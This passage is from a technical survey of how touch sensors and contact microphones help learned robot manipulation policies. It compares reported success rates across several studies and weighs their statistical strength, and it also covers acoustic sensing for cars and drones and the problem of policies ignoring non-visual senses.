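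On the other tasks, every policy had the wrist camera. The robot placed a rigid block in a box in 15 of 25 attempts both with and without touch. Touch raised success from 15 to 19 of 30 with a block that barely fitted and from 19 to 22 of 25 with a sponge, but neither difference was statistically significant. The cameras showed most of what mattered in these tasks. They also showed the hole when the robot had to push a straw through a cup lid, yet touch raised success there from 26 to 39 of 60. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 2% of such experiments, so touch can help with fine alignment even when nothing hides the target.

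### How firm the Toyota result is

Yang and colleagues checked the differences with Barnard's test, which calculates how often two equally good policies would differ by at least the observed amount. Comparing four policies in pairs takes six tests per task, which makes it more likely that one looks significant by luck. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the six probabilities to be below 0.05/6, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on.

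In the most important comparison, touch without the wrist camera did significantly better than the wrist camera without touch on the bag and whiteboard tasks. On the plug task, touch led by 28 successes to 20, but this difference was not significant, since two equally good policies would differ by that much in roughly one experiment in seven. Touch was therefore a good replacement for the wrist camera on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that it could replace the other two cameras, which stayed on throughout.

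How much touch helps with the bag depends on which starting positions are tested. Yang and colleagues ran 40 of the 60 attempts from the right and far right, where the policy with neither touch nor a wrist camera did worst. From the far right, that policy failed all 20 times, while the policy with touch succeeded 15 times. If all five starting positions counted equally, touch would raise success from 34% to 85% without a wrist camera and from 65% to 78% with one. The gain with a wrist camera would be only 13 points and would rest partly on positions with just five attempts.

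The whiteboard results suggest that touch helped most when the robot had no wrist camera. The robot had to pick up an eraser and then wipe away at least half of the marked area. Without a wrist camera, touch raised the number of successful pickups from 23 to 48 of 60, and the share of those pickups that led to a wiped board from 13 of 23 to 43 of 48. With a wrist camera, touch still raised pickups from 31 to 42, but the wiping that followed usually succeeded even without touch (28 of 31, compared with 39 of 42 with touch). A close view was apparently enough for wiping, although the policies picked up the eraser in different situations, so their wiping rates are not fully comparable.

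Adding a wrist camera to a policy that already had touch lowered the observed success rate for the bag and the whiteboard, though neither drop was statistically significant. For the bag, successes fell from 49 to 43 of 60, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The whole drop came from the far-right position, where successes fell from 15 to 9 of 20. Successes at the other positions stayed at 34 of 40. Yang and colleagues could not identify the cause. It might be chance, a difference between training runs, or a policy that makes poor use of the extra images, as has happened in other experiments that added a sense.

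Retraining the policies with different random seeds would help settle this. Each policy came from a single training run, and the statistical tests account for chance variation between attempts but not between training runs. The study also used only one robot, one kind of touch sensor and one kind of policy.

### Six sensors on the same tasks

*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six touch sensors in two laboratories. The cheapest cost $5 each, and one of these measures a single pressure. The most expensive, made by Daimon, costs $965 and uses an internal camera to film a soft membrane as it deforms. The others include FlexiTac, a 3D-printed magnetic sensor called eFlesh, and a contact microphone. For each sensor and task, the researchers trained one ACT policy with the touch readings and one without.

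In one task, a robot had to move a can that was either empty or weighted with marbles. Both cans looked the same, so the scene was ambiguous, like the milk carton. The policies without touch tended to close the gripper to the same in-between width for both cans, while those with touch learned a separate width for each. This is good evidence that touch gave the robot information the cameras could not. The improvement in success rate was less impressive, from 83 to 94 of 120 attempts across the six sensors.

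With the $5 pressure sensor, success stayed at 10 of 20. Its surface is slippery, and the robot usually lifted the heavy can but dropped it halfway. With the Daimon sensor, success fell from 19 to 16 of 20, partly because the robot hit the table. That drop could easily be chance, but the most expensive sensor clearly didn't give the best result on this task.

Touch helped more when the robot had to control contact for longer. Zorin and colleagues tested three sensors on each of two such tasks, with ten attempts per policy. Adding touch raised successes from 6 to 17 of 30 attempts at inserting a plug, and from 13 to 23 of 30 at turning a container while it stayed on the table. Without touch, the robot typically put the plug in the wrong place, pressed lightly and let go. With touch, it slid the plug along the socket and often got it partly in. It then tended to keep pushing and get stuck,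 because the demonstrations included no recoveries.

The sensor's surface also matters, even if the policy never receives the sensor's readings. Among policies without touch, those using grippy, rubbery sensors succeeded in moving the can 81% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those using slippery ones. Turning the container benefits from some slipping, and there the grippy sensors succeeded 35% of the time and the slippery ones 60%. Researchers who compare a bare finger with a rubber-covered sensor could therefore mistake the effect of the rubber for the effect of touch. Zorin and colleagues avoided this by training the policies with and without touch on data from the same fingers, removing only the touch readings for the latter.

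In a further test, they processed FlexiTac's pressure map with an image network, as Yang and colleagues did. Success with the cans fell from 85% to 45%, which is worse than without touch, while success at plug insertion stayed at 30%. The Toyota policies might therefore have done even better with a simpler network for the pressure maps, although the two studies used different tasks and pads.

### Eggs, fruit and a wrench

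Researchers who develop touch sensors have an incentive to test them on tasks that need touch. Zhao, Kuppuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *PolyTouch*, say this is not why they chose their four tasks. Two robot arms worked together to insert an Allen wrench, sort fruit, crack a toy egg and serve a toy fried egg on toast. The claim is hard to accept for fruit sorting, because the fruit looked alike but differed in texture and softness.

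PolyTouch is a robot finger with a contact microphone and a camera that films a soft pad from the inside. The camera can also see nearby objects through side windows. The comparison policy lacked the finger's signals but still had four ordinary cameras, which made it a strong comparison.

| Task | Success without PolyTouch | Success with PolyTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the wrench | 0% | 18% |
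| Sorting fruit | 33% | 46% |
| Cracking the egg | 50% | 54% |
| Serving the egg | 66% | 100% |

The difference for egg cracking is too small to mean much. In the other tasks, the robot made some mistakes only without the finger's signals, pushing the wrench too hard or pressing the spatula down too lightly to get it under the egg. It succeeded in telling blackberries from blueberries 20% of the time without PolyTouch and 80% with it.

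Some of the benefit probably came from sight. The policy without PolyTouch made 11 imprecise grasps, such as holding a tool too close to its end, compared with an average of 3 for the policies with it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the view through the side windows. Because they added all three signals at once, the experiment can't show how much touch alone contributed.

The gain also depended on the amount of training data. With all of the roughly 150 demonstrations of serving the egg, PolyTouch raised success by 34 percentage points. With two-thirds of the demonstrations, it raised success from 13% to 33%. With one-third, the policy never succeeded, with or without PolyTouch. An additional sense gives the policy more to learn, so it may help little until there are enough demonstrations.

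### A sensor with transparent skin

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Tactile-Visual Perception for Learning Multimodal Robot Manipulation*, built TacThru, a fingertip sensor that records images of an object and detects contact with it at the same time. Most camera-based touch sensors have an opaque coating, so the camera inside records only how the gel deforms. TacThru's gel is clear, so its camera records the object through the gel, along with 64 small markers that shift when contact stretches it.

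Each black marker has a white ring around it so that it stays visible against a black object. The software follows the markers with a Kalman filter, which combines the last estimate of a marker's position with the newest measurement. If a marker seems to jump more than 10 pixels between images, the filter ignores the measurement, since the software has probably picked up a spot on the object instead. Because the gel is clear, the sensor can't measure the fine shape of a surface as a sensor with opaque gel can.

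Li and colleagues put TacThru on one finger and an opaque gel sensor on the other, so that all the policies could learn from the same demonstrations. Every policy also had a wrist camera. Over five tasks, with 20 to 24 attempts each, the policy with TacThru succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on average, compared with 66.3% with the opaque sensor and 55.4% with the wrist camera alone.

Results differed widely between tasks. All the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time at putting a bottle in a bowl. Pulling a tissue from a pack was hard with the opaque sensor because paper barely presses on the gel, but TacThru could see the tissue slip. TacThru could also distinguish two bolts of the same shape but different colours. Its advantage in the tissue and bolt tasks came more from a close-up view that the fingers didn't block than from touch.

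Touch mattered when the robot had to hang scissors on a hook. The wrist camera couldn't reliably show whether the handle was on the hook, but the markers moved when the handle was in place. Another task, fitting a cap onto a mount, used both sight and touch. In 15 of 20 attempts the mount stayed visible through the gel, and the robot lined up the cap by sight. In the other five the grasp hid the mount, and the robot used the movement of the markers instead, although nobody had programmed the policy to switch.

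A transparent sensor also has some of a camera's weaknesses. Very strong light can disrupt the exposure and make the software lose track of the markers. Li and colleagues ran their tests with starting positions like those in the demonstrations, so their results give little evidence about performance in unfamiliar scenes.

### Taking things apart in dim light

In *CONTACT*, Saka, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot's cameras can see less. The robot had to take apart small assemblies, for example by pulling a plug out of a socket or releasing an elastic clip. It had a front camera, a wrist camera and a gel sensor on one finger. The policy received the touch readings either as a picture of the gel or as a force map, a 10-by-14 grid of the pressure and sideways pull at each point.

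Under normal lighting, the policy with the force map did best on all five tasks, with 20 attempts each. On two of them, the gain was only 5 percentage points, or one more success. Adding the gel picture lowered success on three tasks. Saka and colleagues also ran five simulated tasks 1,500 times per policy, and the force map raised success on every task by 2 to 7 points. These simulations included only rigid parts.

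They repeated two of the real tasks in dim light.

| Policy | Loose socket, normal light | Loose socket, dim light | Clip, normal light | Clip, dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 80% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Cameras and gel picture | 90% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| Cameras and force map | 95% | 25% | 55% | 55% |

With the socket, touch did nothing to make up for the poor light. The robot has to find the plug and line up its gripper before it can feel anything, and it fails if the cameras can't guide it that far. With the clip, a common difficulty came later, once the robot had grasped it. A centred grasp and a tilted one looked much the same to the cameras but felt clearly different, even in dim light.

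The two identical scores of 55% in the clip result are weak evidence that dim light did no harm, because with 11 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The policies for dim light also learned from 50 new demonstrations recorded in dim light, so the experiment tests sensor degradation but not the distribution shift a robot would face if somebody switched off a lamp.

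### Touch in unfamiliar scenes

None of these real-robot studies measured what touch contributes when the object is hidden and the scene also differs from the training data. Lee and colleagues tried new pegs and a covered camera, but ran only the complete system on the new pegs and reported no numbers for the covered camera.

*TACMIND* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this case, with a simulated benchmark of 28 tasks. In seven of them, trays or boxes hide the objects. Others involve objects that look alike, or sockets that move while the robot tries to insert something. The researchers trained each policy under one set of conditions, then tested it in 12 variants that changed the lighting, the camera's viewpoint or the size of the objects, with 20 attempts per task.

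The TacMind-0 policy adds touch to a vision-language-action model. It predicts the touch readings its planned movement will produce and uses that prediction to adjust the movement. The table compares it with the same model without touch. For each kind of change, the average gives all 28 tasks equal weight.

| Conditions | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 27.7% | 34.1% |
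| Different lighting | 27.5% | 30.7% |
| Different viewpoint | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Different object size | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| All changed conditions | 18.1% | 20.2% |

Touch improved performance by 6.4 percentage points under familiar conditions and 2.1 under changed ones. It compensated only slightly for the cameras when lighting or viewpoint changed, even though those changes did not affect the touch readings. A new viewpoint reduced performance by 19 points for the policy with touch and 15 for the policy without it. Changing the size of the objects removed the advantage of touch almost completely, probably because larger or smaller objects also feel unfamiliar.

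On the longer tasks, Shi and colleagues also ran the policies once from the beginning and once with the object already lined up with its target. From the beginning, TacMind-0 succeeded 7.1% of the time and the policy without touch 6.3%. When the object started in position, the rates were 34.6% and 26.3%. Most failures seem to come from the earlier stages, when the robot has to find, grasp and carry the object. Touch can do little about those failures, which helps explain the small gains. The robot mostly needed better vision first, as it did with the socket in dim light.

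These success rates are low, and a simulated gel only approximates a real one. The Toyota tasks on a real arm could provide a better test. The researchers would keep the four policies, move the scene camera or use an unfamiliar bag, and measure how much of the 60-point gain remained.

### Wear, drift and slow reactions

Touch sensors are now cheap enough to use, at least in research. Zorin and colleagues put the price of the pads in the Toyota experiment at about $35, and found that cheap sensors often did as well as the expensive one. Keeping the sensors working is harder than paying for them, because they have to be soft and they rub against everything the robot picks up.

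Zhao and colleagues measured wear by having a gripper hold a fixed spatula and twist it continuously. Two commercial gels lasted 1.0 and 3.3 hours, while PolyTouch's pad, made of clear adhesive tape, was still working after 35 hours. The team reports a lifespan at least 20 times longer, but it is about 11 times that of the better commercial gel. The test was deliberately harsh, and a robot that mostly moves boxes would wear out its pads more slowly.

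Readings can also change before a sensor breaks. When Zorin and colleagues pressed each of their sensors repeatedly for up to an hour, FlexiTac's readings under pressure stayed consistent, but its reading at rest drifted. Yang and colleagues report that the resting values also change when they replace a pad. Routine maintenance can therefore cause a distribution shift, because the policy was trained on readings from the old pad. Recording the resting values before each task and subtracting them would remove part of the difference, but would not correct a change in how strongly the pad responds.

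The variety of touch sensors makes it harder to collect enough training data. Almost any camera produces a grid of colours, whereas a touch sensor may produce a pressure map, a few magnetic readings or a film of a gel. Zhang and Deng note that data from different sensors can't simply be pooled, and that collections of touch data are orders of magnitude smaller than collections of video. They propose converting the readings to a common force map. The disassembly results offer some support, since the force map worked better than the gel picture. But a force map discards fine texture, which may be needed to tell a blackberry from a blueberry.

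Many policies also react too slowly to catch a slipping object. A person's grip tightens about 74 milliseconds after a small slip, before the person notices it. Zhang and Deng give a range of 10 to 60 steps a second for robot policies, but many carry out several planned steps before they use new sensor readings. In Zorin and colleagues' experiments, the robot carried out 32 steps at a time, at 20 steps a second, so it could go 1.6 seconds without responding to touch. An object sliding at 5 centimetres a second moves about 4 millimetres in 74 milliseconds and 8 centimetres in 1.6 seconds. In the Toyota experiment, ACT made a new plan at every step, which avoids most of this delay.

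A faster controller can also work alongside the slow policy. Zhang and Deng's OmniTacTune leaves a vision policy unchanged and adds a small network that reads the touch sensor and corrects the arm while it carries out each plan. The corrections are limited to 5–15% of the planned movement. After 40 to 80 minutes of practice on a real robot, success on contact-heavy tasks rose from 5–40% to 85–100%.

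Quick corrections still depend on what the sensor can detect. The start of a slip produces vibrations at hundreds of cycles per second, but a pad that takes 99 readings a second can't measure vibrations above about 50 cycles per second, however fast the policy runs.

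## Sound: contact microphones that tell a robot what it has touched

A contact microphone can record the fast vibrations of a slipping object, which a pressure pad misses. It is usually a thin piezoelectric disc, which produces a voltage when it bends. Engineers mount it on or inside a robot's finger, where it takes between 16,000 and 48,000 readings a second. It responds mainly to vibrations that travel through the finger and the object it holds. An ordinary microphone responds to pressure changes in the air, so it picks up voices and fans in the room but very little of a faint scrape at the fingertip.

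*ManiWAV* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2024) compared a contact microphone with a directional air microphone. A robot arm had to slide a fingertip along two to four velcro strips and find one with hooks rather than soft loops. It chose correctly in 9 of 10 attempts with the contact microphone and 3 of 10 with the air microphone, the same as with no microphone.

### What vibrations contain

A knock produces a short burst of vibration, and sliding produces a longer rasp. An object's material affects which frequencies it produces and how quickly they fade.

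*MicCheck* (Oh, Inui and colleagues, 2025) used contact sounds to identify objects. The researchers pressed a cheap wireless clip-on microphone into a gripper so that its foam cover touched the object, which lets an air microphone work as a contact sensor. They recorded taps, knocks, slow presses and strokes on nine surfaces, including a glass cup, a leather case and human skin. From one second of sound, a network correctly identified the surface, or the absence of contact, 92.9% of the time. It mostly confused soft materials with each other. The figure is probably inflated, because the researchers cut long recordings into one-second pieces before dividing them between training and testing. The network may therefore have trained on one second of a recording and been tested on the next.

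Sound can also identify objects hidden from cameras. In *PolyUMI*, Hayes, Krohn and colleagues (2026) had a robot shake a closed box containing gears, thin screws or thick screws. Guessing would be right a third of the time. A network using the wrist camera was right 44% of the time, as was one using a camera-based touch sensor. One using a contact microphone was right 80% of the time. Adding the other senses to the microphone changed the result by no more than two percentage points.

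For slip, Mao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *VibeAct*, put two contact microphones inside each fingertip of a four-fingered hand. They scored slip detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported slips that were real) and recall R (the share of real slips that the network reported):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The network scored 0.913 at detecting slip. Reporting a slip at every moment would have scored about 0.74, since the fingertips were slipping 59% of the time. The exact start of a contact was harder to detect, and the network scored 0.597 on it. Across three tasks on the real hand, a policy with only a depth camera and joint positions succeeded 26.7% of the time on average, and adding the network's estimates raised this to 65.0%.

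### Turning sound into a picture

Most of these systems convert sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. Liu and colleagues' software first reduces the recording to 16,000 values a second. It then cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 400 values (25 milliseconds), each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. For each window, a Fourier transform calculates the energy at each frequency:

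E(k) = |Σ xₙ wₙ e^(−2πikn/400)|².

Here xₙ are the 400 values, wₙ is a weight that fades out both ends of the window, and k counts frequencies in steps of 16,000/400 = 40 cycles per second. The software groups these frequencies into 64 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each band's value so that a loud knock doesn't drown out a quiet scrape. Two seconds of sound become a picture of about 200 columns and 64 rows, in which a tap appears as a thin vertical line and a long slide as a broad smear.

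A window of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T hertz apart, so a longer window distinguishes pitches better but locates the moment of contact less precisely.

A network designed for images can read a spectrogram, but a pattern's height in a spectrogram shows its pitch, while a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. Liu and colleagues therefore preferred a transformer, which uses position codes, to a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. When the robot had to flip a bagel with a spatula, the version with a transformer succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the version with a ResNet (a convolutional network) in 7, and a version using vision alone in 5.

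### Hovering or pressing

ManiWAV's clearest test was wiping a shape off a whiteboard. People recorded 119 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that had a camera and a contact microphone, and a robot arm then used the same kind of gripper. Liu and colleagues ran each policy 20 times and published the result of every attempt, so readers can separate out the attempts in which they changed the table's height or the eraser.

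| Attempts | Sound and vision | Vision only | Sound and vision, trained without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed height or new eraser | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All others | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 17 of 20 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Sound's entire advantage over vision alone came from the tests with changed heights and erasers, so its size depends on what share of the tests included those changes, as with the bag in the Toyota experiment. In those tests, the policy without sound usually left the eraser floating above the board or pressed so hard that the gripper bent.

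The camera sat on the robot's wrist and pointed down, which is a poor angle for judging contact. Suppose the camera is 20 centimetres above the board and the hand rises 1 millimetre, lifting the eraser off the board. The eraser stays in the same place in the image because the camera moves with it, and the board looks 0.5% smaller. In an image 224 pixels wide, a point on the board at the edge of the image moves by about half a pixel. If the hand presses harder instead, the board stops it and the image hardly changes. The microphone picks up a rasp only while the eraser is rubbing the board.

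The policy without sound could still do the task at the usual table height. Maps of its attention suggest that it often estimated contact from the edges of the whiteboard, the table and the room, a shortcut that fails when the table is raised.

### The robot's own noise

A person's hand has no motors, so the demonstrations didn't include the hum that the robot's arm makes when it moves. This hum makes the policy's audio input different from its training data, starting in the first second of every attempt.

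Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding noise to the training recordings. They mixed in everyday background sounds half the time and, independently, one of ten recordings of the arm's motors half the time. Without the added noise, the policy with a microphone did no better than the policy that had none. When they removed all sound below 500 cycles per second, where much of the motor noise lies, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, but it still pressed too hard in most of its failures.

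Cleaning up the sound during the task also worked badly. In the velcro test, a noise-reduction program lowered correct choices from 9 to 4 out of 10, because it also altered the useful part of the signal, which made the sound unlike the training data. Training a network on corrupted photographs often fails to prepare it for other kinds of corruption, but a robot's motor noise is easier to prepare for because engineers can record it beforehand.

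### Ten attempts or twenty

MicCheck also included a task in which a small, inexpensive robot arm had to pick up a plastic bottle cap and pour out a metal screw. Oh and colleagues trained two ACT policies on the same 20 demonstrations, one with the sound removed. The policy with sound succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the one without, which often failed because the soft cap slipped from its grip.

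Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this. It takes the 12 successes in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often a random division would put 8 or more of them in the first group of ten:

(45 × 210 + 10 × 120 + 1 × 45)/125,970 ≈ 0.085.

Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles the probability to about 0.17. Two equally good policies would differ this much in roughly one experiment in six, so the result only suggests that sound helped. The same percentages over 20 attempts each would give about 0.02. ManiWAV's results of 17 and 8 out of 20 give 0.008, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

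MicCheck tested its other tasks only with sound. The robot unplugged a tight connector in all ten attempts. In 13 of 20 attempts it correctly sorted caps by whether they rattled, and in 11 of 20 it correctly sorted note pads by texture. Putting everything in one bin would score 10 out of 20. Some of the sorting failures were aborted attempts, so the robot may have recognised the sounds more often than it sorted the items correctly.

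*Audio-VLA* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contact sound to a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. The team put a microphone on each side of the gripper and trained the model on 40 demonstrations of each task. On a real arm, it completely erased a line from a whiteboard in 60% of attempts with sound and 20% without. It scooped 5 grams of oatmeal in 30% of attempts with sound and 10% without. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten per policy, the probability of a gap at least as large as the whiteboard one would be 0.17 even if sound had no effect, which matches the probability for MicCheck's result.

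Tests under new conditions used a black marker and different shapes on the board for wiping, and a darker oatmeal with different grains for scooping. The model with sound succeeded in 30% of attempts at wiping and 20% at scooping, compared with 10% and 0% for OpenVLA-OFT, which had no sound. The robot still had to find the marks with its cameras, and success at wiping halved even though changing the marker should hardly affect the sound of an eraser.

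The gains in simulation were smaller. On LIBERO, the model with sound scored 97.6%, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. When the lighting and table colours changed, the scores fell to 74.7% and 71.0%. The simulated sound may be easier to use than real sound, because the simulator plays a suitable recording whenever it detects a collision and sets the volume by the force of the impact.

### Learning from ordinary video

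Recordings of a robot's finger touching things are rare on the internet, but recordings of other sounds are plentiful. In *Hearing Touch*, Mejia, Dean and colleagues (2024) started with a network that had learned to match sounds to pictures in more than two million ten-second video clips of animals, music and everyday noises. They combined it with a network pretrained on images and trained a policy on 40 to 60 demonstrations per task. The tests mostly used objects and places that looked quite different from those in the demonstrations.

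| Task | Vision only | Sound, no pretraining | Sound, pretrained on the task's own recordings | Sound, pretrained on internet video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a bagel | 0% | 15.4% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Scooping | 28.1% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| Closing a zip | 44.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

On the bagel task, the policy with pretrained sound was only 10 points better than vision alone in the settings used for training. In new settings it lost about 20 points, while the policy without sound lost 60.

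The weaker policies often moved away from the object before touching anything, so hearing contact doesn't fully explain this robustness. Mejia and colleagues suggest that useful sound features kept the network from relying too heavily on visual details during training. If so, the microphone helped partly by changing what the policy learned from its camera.

Pretraining may not always beat training from scratch. On ManiWAV's bagel task, a convolutional network with the same kind of pretraining succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 18 for the transformer trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues had 283 demonstrations of that task and Mejia and colleagues had 40, so pretraining may matter most when demonstrations are scarce. The networks also differed in design, which makes the comparison less certain.

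### Contacts that sound doesn't capture

Cloth and other soft things make little sound when a robot touches them. Steady pressure makes none, so pressing with 1 newton of force can sound the same as pressing with 10 if nothing moves. A network can keep a record that a contact began and has not ended, but a pressure pad measures the contact directly. Mao and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of 0.965 for whether a fingertip was touching anything, but always answering "yes" would have scored 0.92.

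Even a clear sound may not give the robot all the information it needs. Hayes and colleagues had a robot hold a screwdriver horizontally and loosen its grip just enough for the tool to swing down without falling. The policy with only a microphone failed all ten times. Vision alone succeeded twice, touch alone three times, touch and sound together seven times, and all three senses eight times. Touch and sound may work better together because the sound indicates that the screwdriver is slipping, while the image from the touch sensor shows its angle. On another task, screwing in a light bulb, the policy with only a camera did best, since the bulb lights up when it is in.

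Background noise is less of a problem for a contact microphone than for one that records sound through the air. ManiWAV's whiteboard policy succeeded in 3 of 4 attempts with white noise, construction noise or music playing. The clip-on microphone used by Oh and colleagues was more exposed to noise, and they attribute some sorting errors to sound from the room and the motors.

The same contact can also produce different sounds. Mao and colleagues list the finger's material, the glue, the microphone's position and the object's texture among the causes. When they trained their detector only on objects fixed to a table, it scored 0.384 at detecting the start of contact with movable objects. Further training on movable objects raised the score to 0.597. Giving each finger its own network worked slightly better than having the fingers share one, so even fingers of the same design don't sound quite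 alike.

### Hearing at a distance

Microphones that record airborne sound can detect things a robot hasn't touched. *S2A2*, a 2026 system, gives a robot arm the estimated position of a sound's source. Sound can also reach a car from behind a building, where the car's cameras, lidar and radar usually detect nothing.

Waymo puts several microphones around the sensor dome of its cars, arranged to reduce wind noise. It says they can often detect a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle is visible, but gives no figures. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested siren detection with two microphones on a car in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*. At distances of 10 to 50 metres, their system detected 99.16% of sirens, with a median error of 9.64° in direction and 9.30 metres in distance. That is accurate enough to tell a car roughly where to expect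 an emergency vehicle. However, the detection rate doesn't count false alarms, and *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) notes that emergency vehicles sometimes drive without sirens.

Ordinary cars are audible too. Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020), in *Hearing What You Cannot See*, put 56 microphones on a car's roof and recorded vehicles approaching blind corners in Delft. Sound bounces off walls, so the loudest direction may be the wrong one, and they trained a classifier on the sound energy arriving from every direction in front of the car. With the car stationary, the classifier was 92% accurate more than a second before a camera-based detector reached the same accuracy. With the car moving, it was 84% accurate on one type of street. For safety, the junctions had no other motor traffic, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on a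 busy street.

Sound can also replace light for measuring distance. An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse too high for people to hear and times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if the echo returns after t seconds, the obstacle is about 343t/2 metres away. Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, built a drone that avoids obstacles with two such sensors, using the difference between their echoes to tell which side an obstacle is on. The sensors' sound waves are about 6.5 millimetres long, so they pass through fog much as radar does.

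The main difficulty was propeller noise, which can be stronger than the echo. Velmurugan and colleagues put a foam shield between the propellers and the sensors, and trained a network to find faint echoes that persist across the last 32 pulses. In artificial fog that reduced camera visibility to less than 0.75 metres, the drone crossed the obstacle course without a collision in 18 of 20 flights (a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%). It succeeded in all 20 flights in near darkness and 15 of 20 in artificial snow.

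They didn't fly the same courses with a camera, but they compared the sensors on an obstacle one metre away. The depth camera failed in the fog and the lidar became less accurate. Radar still worked in the fog, but it missed a thin plastic film that the ultrasound detected.

The drone's sensors reach only about 1.7 metres, and they sometimes detected thin poles and trees too late, at less than 40 centimetres. On a simpler course, the drone's success rate fell from 100% at 1 metre per second to 73% at 2 metres per second. A car at motorway speed would travel 1.7 metres in about a twentieth of a second.

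## When a robot ignores the sense it was given

A touch sensor can work perfectly and still have no effect on what a robot does, because a learned policy often comes to rely on its cameras and neglect everything else. Researchers call this modality collapse. (*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, in which a robot always uses the same hand although either would do.)

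### Why training favours the camera

In *Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot taking an object out of an opaque container. For the first 90% of the movement, the camera shows where the gripper should go. Touch becomes essential in the last 10%, inside the container. They argue that training treats such a rarely active signal as noise.

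A robot trained by behaviour cloning can learn to neglect touch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a demonstration has 90 steps of approach and 10 of contact, and training minimises the average squared error over all 100. Using touch would cut the typical contact error from 2 mm to 1 mm, which lowers the average by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3. Using the images slightly better would cut the typical approach error from 3 mm to 2.8 mm, which lowers the average by 0.9 × (9 − 7.84), or about 1.0. Training therefore rewards the small improvement in the approach about three times as much, although the millimetre gained during contact is more likely to decide whether the gripper closes on the object.

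Classical fusion avoids this problem by weighting each sense by its reliability at that moment. A policy that learns from demonstrations has no preset weights. ANYmal's gate learned something similar from training that included many incorrect maps. In most demonstrations, however, the cameras work throughout, so relying on them never raises the training error.

Adding touch can also make a robot perform worse. When Chen and colleagues had a real robot pick a marker out of an opaque bag, a policy with only cameras succeeded 35% of the time. Joining the touch features to the image features lowered this to 5%. The policy with touch got stuck in the bag without grasping anything, whereas one that ignored touch would have done about as well as the camera-only policy. With only 80 demonstrations, the network may have learned coincidental links between touch readings and movements.

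In the Toyota experiment, by contrast, the same kind of pressure pad added 60 percentage points on a very similar task when the robot had no wrist camera. The Toyota policy learned from more than twice as many demonstrations, used a different learning method and processed the pressure maps with a pretrained network. Any of these could explain the different results, which show that a simple combination of senses can work well but can also fail badly.

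### When all the cameras cut out

A policy that relies too heavily on vision is also vulnerable when the images stop arriving. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested this at Fujitsu and Waseda University with a two-armed robot in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. The policy received images from three cameras, a written instruction and the motor currents, which change when an arm meets resistance. It planned a batch of movements at a time, and in the test with vision loss, it had a 10% chance of receiving no camera images for each new plan.

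Successes fell from 14 of 30 to 2 of 30. Chance would produce a difference this large in only about one experiment in a thousand. Losing a tenth of the images affects most attempts. If an attempt takes 20 plans, the cameras work for all of them only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If a single plan made without images always ruined an attempt, the expected number of successes would fall from 14 to between 1 and 2.

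Shikada and colleagues' remedy builds on modality dropout, an older technique in which a program randomly removes one of the senses from some training examples, so that the policy has to manage without it. Their version, targeted modality dropout, removes whichever sense the policy currently depends on most. It works as follows:

1. The program estimates the policy's dependence on each sense from its attention weights. The policy represents image patches, words and motor currents as lists of numbers called tokens. The dependence p on a sense is the share of all attention that goes to its tokens, averaged over the layers.
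2. It selects the sense with the largest share.
3. In the next training step, it sets all tokens of that sense to zero in some of the examples. The probability of this rises from 0 to 0.6 early in training and returns to 0 by the end.
4. It also adds a reward for spreading attention evenly. Training minimises

   error − 0.001 × H, where H = −Σ p log p.

H is the entropy of the three senses' shares of attention. It is largest, at about 1.10, when the shares are equal. If vision gets 95% and the other two senses split the rest evenly, H is about 0.23.

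The table shows successes out of five attempts per task. Random dropout chose the sense to remove at random and had no entropy term.

| Task | Standard training | Standard, vision loss | Targeted dropout | Targeted, vision loss | Random dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Closing a zip | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening a zip | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Folding a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
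| Throwing away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pulling out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

With vision loss, 15 successes against 2 is strong evidence that the new training helped. The total stayed at 15 without images only because two more successes with the plug offset one fewer at each of two other tasks. Losing images is very unlikely to have made the plug easier to pull out, so the two extra successes were probably chance. Five attempts are too few to compare individual tasks, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

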